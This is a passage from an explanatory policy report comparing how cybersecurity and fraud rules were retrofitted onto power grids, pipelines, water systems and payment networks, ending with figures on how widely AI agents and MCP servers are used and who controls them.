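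In January 2008, FERC approved the first set of cyber standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), and ordered significant changes to them (FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security*). There are now 14 standards, which cover areas such as listing important equipment, training staff, controlling access, installing patches and vetting suppliers. Industry volunteers draft the standards, the industry votes on them, and FERC approves them or sends them back.

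### Duties that grow with importance

Since 2013 the standards have sorted equipment by how much damage its misuse could do to the grid. Operators must meet the most requirements for high-impact systems, such as large control centres, fewer for medium-impact systems, and the fewest for low-impact systems. According to FERC, the standards generally apply to equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more, which leaves out most of the local lines that bring power to homes.

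Focusing on high-impact systems is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but most systems are low-impact, and many small failures can add up to a large one. Losing one 50-megawatt wind farm barely matters to a national grid, but losing 100 at once removes 5,000 megawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce.

In *Order No. 918* (March 2026), FERC addressed part of this problem by approving a new standard that requires owners of low-impact systems to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that the standard requires owners to detect intruders but doesn't require enough of a response. FERC replied that owners must already have an incident response plan, and declined to add response deadlines.

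NERC itself thinks its standards cover too little. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) concludes that most of the technology that runs the grid now falls outside the high- and medium-impact tiers, partly because of the growth of small wind and solar sites. It adds that data sent using old protocols such as Modbus often crosses telephone companies' networks unencrypted, over links the standards do not cover.

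The drafting process may have helped keep the coverage narrow. One person interviewed by Sahin and colleagues had seen representatives of low-impact utilities join drafting teams just to keep their systems out of a standard. This is one person's account, but it resembles Dickinson's argument that companies with the most at stake tend to shape technology rules, although here smaller companies did so.

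### Audits and fines

Utilities have to check for new security patches every 35 days and document the review. An interviewee who had worked as both an auditor and an implementer said this was probably the industry's biggest waste of time, because many suppliers don't say which of their patches concern security. Fourteen of the 22 interviewees complained that the standards allow no mistakes. A utility that reviews 1,000 devices ten times a year makes 10,000 checks. If it gets 99.9 percent of them right, it still commits ten violations.

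Proving compliance also takes a lot of time. One consultant knew of a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one employee.

Five of the CIP standards accounted for more than 800 reported violations in 2025, while the most-violated standard on ordinary grid operations accounted for 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). These counts could reflect poor security, strict rules or honest reporting, so they are a weak guide to how safe the grid is. FERC (2025) found in its own audits that most procedures met the requirements, though some potential violations and security risks remained.

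The best-known penalty came in 2019, when a utility agreed to pay $10 million over 127 violations. The previous record was $2.7 million, according to the law firm Steptoe. NERC kept the company's name secret for security reasons, but E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* cited sources identifying it as Duke Energy. The fine was less than $1.50 for each of Duke's more than 7 million customers. Seventeen of the interviewees thought fines were essential, and 12 thought they were too weak to deter every company.

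### Whether the grid became safer

All 22 interviewees said the standards give the industry a baseline of security. People who have built careers on a set of rules are likely to see some value in them, but many of the interviewees were also severe critics. CIRI's *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (2019) describes a study in which the social scientist Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and his colleague Rebecca Slayton found that the standards had reduced many cyber risks to the grid, but not all, and may at times have made some worse.

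A rule can make security worse when its details become outdated. The standards require passwords of at least eight characters that mix several character types. Security specialists now often prefer long phrases that are easier to remember, but one interviewee said the standards do not allow these. A new standard can take two to four years to come into force, so a mistake may last a long time. Audits can also do harm by taking staff away from security work.

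It is much harder to establish whether attacks became less frequent or less damaging. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, asked whether the assumption that the grid had become more secure rested on data or speculation. Incident reports do not answer the question. Utilities reported just three attempted compromises in 2024, according to Miller's *Four Years In*, but an interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that utilities see hundreds or thousands of attempts a day and have no clear definition of which ones count. Eight interviewees said utilities hesitate to report because they do not trust how the authorities will use the information.

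Better reporting would help only a little, because a cyberattack that blacks out part of the United States would be so rare that there could be none in the decade before a rule or the decade after, whether or not the rule worked. There is also no good comparison group, since the standards applied to the whole high-voltage grid and the companies outside it run different equipment. The CIP standards clearly changed how utilities manage old systems, but the case that they prevented attacks rests on specialists' judgement and the plausibility of the measures.

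### Pipelines get rules within weeks

In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The company shut down its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline for nearly a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded by issuing the first mandatory cyber security rules for American pipelines.

Operators complained that some of the rules suited office computers better than industrial equipment, where a hurried change can disrupt operations or endanger people (SecurityWeek). In July 2022 TSA replaced the most detailed rules with a version it described as performance-based rather than prescriptive (TSA, 2022).

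| Subject | Directive of July 2021 | Directive of July 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | All systems | Systems whose compromise could disrupt operations |
| Passwords | Reset all of them by fixed dates in 2021 | The company sets a schedule and documents other protection where it cannot reset them |
| Patches | Install within 30 days | The company ranks patches by risk, starting with flaws that attackers are known to use |
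| Malicious software | Weekly scans | Continuous monitoring |

Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, disputes the label "performance-based" for the 2022 pipeline directive. He gives the American rule for child-resistant medicine bottles as an example of a real performance standard. In a test with 200 young children, at least 85 percent must fail to open the bottle within five minutes. The manufacturer can design the cap however it likes, and the regulator can measure the result. No one can run such a test on a pipeline's security, because nobody knows how many attackers will try or how skilled they will be. The directive requires companies to have plans and procedures, and an inspector can confirm that these exist without learning how well they work.

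The rarity of serious attacks is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to set outcomes and leave the methods to companies. Making banks pay for cash-machine fraud works because fraud happens every day and each theft causes a measurable loss. A pipeline company may go twenty years without a serious attack, so a rule that only punishes losses gives it little feedback about whether its precautions are adequate. Dempsey recommends prescribing particular measures where the right one is well known and requiring companies to assess their own risks elsewhere.

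The directives expire, which gives them one advantage over the grid standards. The TSA has repeatedly renewed and amended them (TSA). It rewrote the worst provisions within a year, while a new grid standard can take up to four years. Collingridge would probably have approved, since he wanted decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, but a company planning a ten-year upgrade might prefer a rule that stays the same.

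### Water gets a rule and loses it

On 3 March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the states in a memorandum that existing regulations required inspectors to evaluate the cyber security of control equipment during *sanitary surveys*, the periodic inspections of drinking-water systems (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*). Water systems would have had to correct serious weaknesses the inspectors found.

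Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two associations of water utilities sued (The Record (2023)). The associations argued that state inspectors were not qualified to judge cyber security and that the public notices required after an inspection could reveal weaknesses to attackers (Water Finance & Management's *EPA pulls back cybersecurity rule*). In July a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew it on 11 October, before the court had decided the case.

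Six weeks later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to switch to manual operation. Inspectors visit most systems only every few years, so the requirement would probably not have reached Aliquippa in time.

### Why one sector kept its rules and another did not

The most obvious difference was legal authority. Congress had told FERC to approve cyber security standards for existing equipment. In 2007 it had also ordered the TSA to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspect their facilities (TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-01D*). The EPA relied on a new reading of older regulations that did not mention cyber security, and its opponents attacked that reading.

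The size of the operators mattered too. A regulator can negotiate with 100 pipeline companies, but the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. If an inspection and repairs cost $50,000, a city utility with 500,000 households pays 10 cents per household, while a village system with 500 households pays $100 per household. Power companies can usually ask their regulators to let them recover such costs through customers' bills. A village can also raise its water rates, but the increase would have to be large, and the EPA could not provide any money through its memorandum.

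Smaller utilities also need more detailed rules. Seven of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said that large utilities like flexible standards, but small ones lack the staff to work out their own solutions and want detailed instructions. One described a town in a very poor county that could not hire specialists because its employees had to live there. The flexible approach that satisfied pipeline operators would probably not suit water systems well.

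An alternative is to put the duty on equipment suppliers, because thousands of small utilities cannot each become expert in security, and a much smaller number of manufacturers supply them all. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a buyer's guide, warns that many industrial products come with weak authentication, insecure default settings and old protocols, which make them costly for their owners to defend. It encourages utilities to ask for more secure products. But a village buying two controllers has little bargaining power, which is an argument for regulating the products themselves.

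### Europe regulates the operators and the products

The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022) covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, water and health. They must manage their cyber risks, and after a significant incident they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, each country must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

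NIS2 generally excludes organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of €10 million or less. That spares small operators the costs that helped defeat the American water rule, but leaves many small sites unprotected. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024. The following month, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not having fully done so. A similar delay followed the cookie rules.

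The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires anyone who sells hardware or software in the EU that connects to a device or network to design it securely and fix its vulnerabilities (cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers must provide security updates for a period that reflects how long people will use the product, normally at least five years. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

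Article 69 exempts products sold before that date from the new requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards (Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*). A factory that buys a controller in November 2027 and keeps it for 25 years could therefore run an exempt device until 2052. The exemption may also discourage manufacturers from making major improvements to old products, since these could bring the products under the Act.

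Without an exemption, manufacturers would have had to redesign or recall equipment they sold decades ago, and some of those companies no longer exist. The one duty the Act sets for products sold before the deadline is that manufacturers must report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (Springflod's *Article 69 Transitional provisions*). That duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). An owner who learns of a flaw in an old controller can disconnect it or watch it more closely, even if no patch comes.

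### How many devices are open to the internet

Outsiders can count how many industrial devices answer connections from the public internet, so this exposure is one of the few measures of control-system security they can track over time. An exposed device may or may not be protected against unauthorized access.

The number of exposed industrial control systems rose for several years but seems to have levelled off. The SANS Internet Storm Center found about 30,000 more worldwide in 2024 than in 2021. *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*, by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, reported a 12 percent rise in a single year. Bitsight expected the number to reach 200,000, but its monthly counts in 2025 averaged about 170,000 (Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026)).

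Warnings about particular products may have had some effect. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four types of equipment that Iranian hackers had previously targeted. The number exposed fell for all four between June 2025 and March 2026. The largest fall was 30.9 percent, for a fuel-station system, and the smallest was 2.8 percent, for the brand of controller that the hackers took over in Aliquippa. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed without figures for similar products that nobody had warned about.

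These counts are weak evidence of whether the laws worked. Censys found that more than 80 percent of the exposed British control panels it identified were for building systems such as heating, which the rules for power and pipelines do not cover. A power company could obey every CIP standard while thousands of office blocks and small waterworks put their equipment online. But security agencies have recommended for years that operators take devices off the public internet, which costs far less than replacing them, so the continued exposure does show the limits of advice.

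### What recent attackers reached

Official accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe attacks on many small sites. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt, and Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In October, Canada's cyber security agency reported that intruders had tampered with water pressure at a utility, a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, and the temperature and humidity in a grain silo.

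The most serious case was in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's cyber emergency team, reported that on 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating, and the heating plant kept supplying heat. The attack resembled the coordinated attack on many low-impact sites that FERC had worried about.

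American agencies warned in 2026 that, since March, intruders had been stealing controllers' project files and altering what operators saw on their screens. The agencies linked the attacks to Iran. *Censys Finds 3,891 US Industrial Hosts Exposed in Iran-Linked OT Campaign Context* (2026) reports that 5,219 devices of the type involved were reachable from the internet, about three-quarters of them in the United States.

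The cases are better evidence that rules focused on the biggest sites leave a real danger elsewhere than that those rules are working. Strict rules may have protected large sites and pushed attackers towards small ones, but small sites may also be easier to enter, and large companies may be better at keeping incidents quiet.

### Putting a fence around old equipment

Owners can rarely replace all their old equipment, so most try to control who can reach it. They divide the network into zones, allow only necessary traffic between them, make remote users prove their identity and monitor for unusual activity. Operators told CISA that these measures were more predictable and easier to justify than secure protocols. Regulators have largely accepted this approach. The version of the pipeline directive that took effect in May 2025 requires companies to identify their critical systems, separate their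 networks, control access and monitor continuously (Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025)).

Putting a gateway in front of old controllers can cost much less than replacing them. If a plant had 50 controllers that cost $5,000 each to replace, it would spend $250,000 to replace them all, plus the cost of lost production. A $20,000 gateway can check who is sending a command before passing it on, without any change to the controllers.

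But the gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. The controllers behind it still act on any message in the right format, so an intruder who gets onto the inner network, perhaps through a supplier's laptop, can command all 50. A faulty AI agent that the owner had connected there could do the same. Splitting the plant into five zones would cut the number within reach to ten, but the owner would have to buy and maintain more equipment.

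Monitoring has a different weakness because it depends on someone acting on the alarm. An interviewee told Sahin and colleagues that a good portion of utilities don't have staff on watch around the clock. At those utilities, an alert at two in the morning may wait until the office opens. Monitoring can also miss a command that looks routine but comes at the wrong moment, since the old protocols don't identify the sender.

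Separation does not remove a plant's dependence on other systems either. At Colonial the ransomware hit the business computers, and the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution while it worked out how far the attack had spread. Better separation might have made its managers confident enough to keep pumping. But a company that cannot measure deliveries or send bills may still have to stop, even if its control systems are well protected.

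Regulators also find separation hard to verify. Anyone could check from outside whether a federal agency had met its email deadline, but an inspector has to go inside a plant, or rely on its paperwork, to learn whether its zones are separate. Staff add connections for good reasons, such as letting a supplier diagnose a fault, and may forget to remove them, so a network that passed inspection one year can have a gap the next.

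CISA and its partners now encourage operators to adopt *zero trust*, in which every user and device must prove its identity even inside the network (CISA (2026)). The TSA dropped a zero-trust requirement from its pipeline rules in 2022. Old controllers cannot check identities themselves, so operators would have to do it at nearby gateways. Richard Groome, a specialist at the security firm e2e-assure, argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment and will have to get it when they buy new equipment. Owners will also have to switch controllers bought this decade to post-quantum cryptography while they are still in service.

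## Whether stronger payment checks cut fraud or moved it

For decades, shop card terminals accepted any card that carried the right numbers, whoever had made it. Old factory controllers had much the same weakness. Payment fraud is easier to measure than sabotage, so payments are a better test of who pays for a retrofit and whether the harm moves elsewhere.

### Why cards were easy to copy

When a customer pays in a shop, the terminal reads the card's number and expiry date and sends them to the shop's bank with the amount. That bank forwards the request through a network such as Visa to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account and replies within seconds. The issuer never sees the card or the customer, so it has to judge the request by the data.

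The data on a magnetic stripe is the same at every purchase. A thief who hides a reader in a fuel pump can copy it onto a blank card, and the issuer then receives exactly what the real card would have sent. Online, the thief doesn't need a blank card, because shoppers type in the card's numbers.

The chip in a payment card creates a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless the next time, but the chip cannot protect a purchase on a website that asks only for the printed numbers. Anyone planning the switch to chips could therefore expect some criminals to move online.

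### American card networks move the loss

Several countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for them. The United States adopted them later, without a law requiring it. Banks had to pay for new cards and shops for new terminals, and neither was much use without the other. Banks generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, so shops had little reason to go first.

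In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that the rules on who paid for fraud would change on 1 October 2015. From then on, the loss would fall on whichever side still relied on the magnetic stripe, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015). If a customer had a chip card and the shop had no chip terminal, the shop paid. If both sides had upgraded, or neither had, the bank still paid. Fuel stations had until October 2020.

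Chips handled less than 5 percent of in-person card spending in 2015 and nearly 90 percent by 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025). Early in the switch to chips, counterfeit card fraud fell by 14 percent, from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, according to *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). But fraud using stolen account numbers, which usually happens online or by phone, rose by 20 percent over the same period, from $2.88 billion to $3.46 billion.

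### Subtracting what moved

The same survey of card networks divides all card fraud into in-person and remote payments. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, so total card fraud rose by about $0.4 billion.

That comparison understates the chip's effect, because Americans also spent more on their cards. In 2015 criminals took $12.17 of every $10,000 spent in person and $15.45 of every $10,000 spent remotely. Applying those rates to 2016 spending (about $3.12 trillion in person and $2.44 trillion remotely) gives the fraud there would have been if only spending had changed.

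| Type of payment | Fraud in 2015 | Fraud in 2016 | 2016 fraud at 2015 rates | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | $3.79 billion | $0.88 billion less |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | $3.77 billion | $0.80 billion more |
| Both | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion | $7.57 billion | $0.09 billion less |

After allowing for growth and some rounding, the rise in remote fraud offset about nine-tenths of the fall in shop fraud. The net reduction was only about 1 percent of all card fraud.

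These figures cannot show that the chip caused either change. Remote fraud was already rising before most Americans used chips. A separate survey of banks found that the rate on debit cards rose from $9.87 to $16.31 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, or about $2 a year. If the rate for all cards would have risen by $2 in 2016 anyway, criminals who moved out of shops could account for only $1.26 of the actual $3.26 rise. Their share would be about $0.31 billion, and the net saving from chips would be nearer $0.57 billion.

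However, some of the fall in card fraud in shops might have happened without chips. Card fraud had risen by more than 60 percent in the three years to 2015, so 2015 may have been an unusually bad year, like 1955 on Connecticut's roads. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

Later research gives less support to the idea that fraud simply moved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) found that the remote fraud rate on debit cards did not rise significantly after the 2015 change, but its explanation is that criminals may have had little reason to move because fraud in shops was still fairly easy.

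### The old stripe stays on the card

American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes as a backup. A thief can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then read the stripe instead. If the shop has a chip terminal, the bank that approved the payment generally bears the loss, so the shop has little financial reason to refuse the card. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, notes that card networks could act against shops that fell back on the stripe too often.

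On debit payments through networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back up to $9.10 by 2021. Hayashi suspects that hidden card readers are part of the reason for the rise. On the networks that grew out of cash machines and usually require a PIN, the rate rose at first but had fallen from $3.20 to $1.70 by 2021.

Stolen cards also remained usable because payments did not require a PIN. In the United States, Visa and Mastercard first paired the chip with a signature, then dropped the signature in 2018. Between 2015 and 2021, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on this type of network almost tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000.

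France and Australia, where people use chips with PINs, had counterfeit fraud of about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021. Their banking systems differ from America's in other ways, and the US had more fraud to begin with. Still, the gap is so wide that the American design probably explains some of it. The gap also counts against the idea that a rule assigning losses will always do better than one requiring a specific measure. The American rule assigned losses, but it excused anyone who had installed a chip terminal, even if the stripe was still in use.

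The rule clearly moved the cost of fraud. By 2021, shops were losing $7.90 and banks $4.30 per $10,000 of in-person debit spending on the Visa and Mastercard type of network. Cardholders lost $2.50, which surprised Hayashi because neither the law nor the networks' rules on cardholder protection had changed. Shops are generally liable for remote fraud too, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) note, so the loss from any fraud that moved online often shifted from a bank to a shop.

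### Europe requires two proofs

Since 2019, European Union payments law has required *strong customer authentication* to reduce remote fraud. Customers must prove their identity with evidence from two of three categories: something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A password and a PIN together do not qualify, because a thief who tricks someone into revealing one can probably get the other. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else.

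Requiring two proofs of identity for every bus fare would be a nuisance, so the rules allow exemptions. Banks can skip the check for small contactless payments, regular payments, payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted, payments through secure corporate systems, and online purchases that their software rates as low-risk. Small contactless payments made up 79 percent of the card transactions without strong authentication in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*.

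In their latest joint report, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank concluded that the requirement still works against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. Total fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The EBA (2025) calls the rate stable, at around 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, or €1 in every €50,000. Rounding could hide a large change, however, since a rate that rose by half, from 0.0016 to 0.0024 percent, would still round to 0.002 percent.

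Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Strong authentication probably explains part of this gap, but payments to distant, unfamiliar sellers would be riskier whatever the rules.

Comparing authenticated and exempt payments inside Europe has the opposite problem, because banks choose the safest payments to exempt. Suppose that without authentication, 1 in 10,000 low-risk payments and 10 in 10,000 high-risk payments are fraudulent, and that authentication halves fraud wherever a bank uses it. If the bank authenticates only the high-risk payments, the fraud rate will be 1 in 10,000 for exempt payments and 5 in 10,000 for authenticated ones. Authentication would look harmful even though it had halved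 fraud among the payments it covered. This may be why Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA-ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report* notes higher fraud rates in some authenticated transactions.

Fraud also varies between exemptions. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports very low rates for secure corporate payments, but higher rates for some payments to trusted recipients and between a customer's own accounts. The trusted list is useful to thieves because once a victim adds a thief to it, later payments to that thief can go through without further checks.

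A thief can also trick the customer into approving the payment. Two proofs of identity confirm who is paying, but they can't show whether that person has been deceived. The EBA says this kind of manipulation is growing. Credit transfers, in which the customer sends money straight from a bank account, made up more than half of the €4.2 billion.

European law is putting more of the loss on banks. In October 2026 the EU's highest court considered the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her to a fake copy of her bank's website, then used her login details to take about €700. Her bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them.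 The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it has to prove gross negligence. Berryman (2026), in *The monitoring you have to prove*, describes a draft EU regulation that would go further. A card issuer that couldn't show it had monitored a payment for fraud would have to refund it, even if the customer had passed the authentication check.

### Britain makes banks repay people who were tricked

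British banks call it *authorised push payment fraud* when a criminal persuades someone to send money. Consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Many big banks had already joined a voluntary repayment code, whose members returned 68 percent of their customers' losses that year, compared with 17 percent at firms outside it.

Since October 2024 banks have had to repay victims in most cases, up to £85,000 a claim and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, usually, transfers between a person's own accounts.

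Splitting the loss between the two banks was the biggest change. The receiving bank holds the account the criminal uses, so it may be able to spot a new account that suddenly receives a lot of money from strangers. Before the rule, it generally paid nothing, whether or not it had joined the code.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before banks had begun preparing. The value of these scams was 21 percent lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. Frontier counted only scams reported within six months, so that later scams would not look rarer because victims had had less time to report them.

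The rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier relied partly on differences in how much firms improved. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. This pattern fits the idea that firms with the most to lose tried hardest, but regression to the mean could produce some of it.

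The interviews are better evidence. One firm outside the old code said the prospect of repaying victims had triggered a review led by its chief executive. It then began holding back risky payments and monitoring incoming ones, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Other firms said they would have made many of the improvements anyway. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* goes too far in describing the whole reduction as "due to the policy".

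Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of the £39 million increase, the net fall in fraud was £34 million, less than half the headline figure. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rule, and Frontier's total includes many of them.

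The rule also cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the full £39 million for scams abroad, which gives a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true benefit is positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but Frontier could not estimate how much fraud would have grown.

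More recent figures are less encouraging. In the first half of 2026, losses to authorised push payment fraud were £316 million, 22 percent more than a year earlier, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2 percent (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)). The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam when a bank closes the claim. Frontier attributed a similar rise in 2025 to the resulting delay, because victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. That explanation is less convincing for 2026, because a scam that took 18 months to reach the early 2026 statistics happened in late 2024, when the rule was already in force or about to be. The increase may come from payments outside the rule, but it could also mean that the early gains are fading.

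Victims are better off in any case. Banks now return 65 percent of the money lost to these scams, up from 54 percent, which is worth £39 million a year to customers. Banks' total repayments have not risen, because losses have fallen. Frontier found no sign of moral hazard among customers, but only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in early 2025, so this is a weak test. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months.

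The banks mainly complain that they pay for other companies' failures. About 69 percent of cases begin on online platforms, but these account for only 30 percent of the money lost. Most of the rest is lost to scams that start in other ways, including phone calls and text messages. A bank sees only the last step, when the victim may already trust the criminal completely. A platform could stop the scam earlier by removing the fake advertisement, but it bears none of the loss under this rule.

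### Why payments are easier to change

Payment firms need a licence, so regulators know who they are and can shut them out. In Britain, 23 firms handle 95 percent of the instant bank transfers used in most of these scams. America's water regulator had to deal with far more organisations, which were also much smaller.

Card networks can also rewrite their contracts with banks, which lets a few companies change the incentives for millions of shops. That control let them cut off sellers who advertised through spam, and it would let them enforce spending limits on AI agents. No company has comparable control over email, although Gmail comes close.

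Payment equipment also turns over much faster than factory equipment. Banks already replaced cards every few years when they expired, so they could add chips to most of them without a recall. The magnetic stripe was the one awkward old component, and the card networks could have set an end date for it.

Because fraud is frequent and banks measure it in money, a bank can compare the cost of a new check with the losses it prevents, and an evaluator can subtract the losses that moved elsewhere. But financial losses are only part of the harm. In a survey that Frontier cites, 85 percent of scam victims described long-term effects that a refund does not undo, such as distress or a loss of trust in others.

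## How AI agents in use compare with the earlier systems

Regulators could change payment systems more easily because a few licensed firms control them. Control over AI agents is more mixed, because a handful of companies supply most of the underlying models but anyone can write the software around a model or the tools it uses. How hard it will be to make agents safer later depends on how widely people already use them and on who can alter them.

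### How far agents have spread

Many companies were trying AI agents by the middle of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes very light use, so a firm where three employees tried a coding agent counts the same as a bank that relies on agents to check new customers.

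Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, showing that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 percent. Non-human traffic also includes older software such as search-engine crawlers, so agents account for only part of it. The growth figure doesn't establish their current share either, because an 18-fold rise could have taken them from 0.1 percent of requests to about 2 percent, or from 1 percent to 18 percent.

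Adoption of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is easier to track. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible servers by February 2026, 15 months after Anthropic released the protocol. The internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers. But many of the 70,000 may be abandoned or experimental projects.

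Downloads are growing quickly too. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, which provide code for building servers and the apps that connect to them. Monthly downloads had quadrupled since the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). One project can download the same kit many times, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

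*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of dependence. Its October audit of 22 leading technology and AI companies found that 16 used MCP in their own products. Only five used Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents work with one another.

AI agents are increasingly used to take actions as well as read information. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 tools on public MCP servers and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27 percent of estimated use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein could not see whether people ran the tools they downloaded. Software development accounted for 90 percent of server downloads, so most other industries probably depend on agents much less.

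### Hosted agents and self-run agents

A *hosted agent*, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, runs on its provider's computers. The provider can change it for every customer at once or close a misused account. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 23 were fully closed source, and nearly all relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A *self-run agent* runs on the user's own machine. The best known is OpenClaw, free software released in November 2025 that people connect to their files, email and calendars. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 360,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and researchers had recorded over 100 vulnerabilities in it. Users can extend such agents with add-ons from outside developers, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning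 service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons. Pirch and colleagues think these agents have the "broadest and least centrally governed attack surface" of any available to the public.

Many self-run agents still send their requests to a hosted model, whose provider can refuse a request or improve the model. An agent that uses an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, has no such provider, and the model's developer cannot repair or recall the copies people already have. A rule that binds model providers could therefore cover much of the self-run software, but not agents that run on downloaded models.

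Employers may not know which agents their staff have installed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that searches company computers for unapproved agents. It missed MCP servers that a developer had set up in a project's folder, because it read only the settings in the user's profile. A local server normally has the same permissions as the person who runs it, so one the company overlooks could read or delete anything that employee can. The US National Archives similarly struggled to find every vendor that sent email in its name.

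### Adding logins after launch

MCP began as a way to connect an agent to programs on the same computer, and its first version did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. Developers then began putting servers on the internet, where strangers could reach them.

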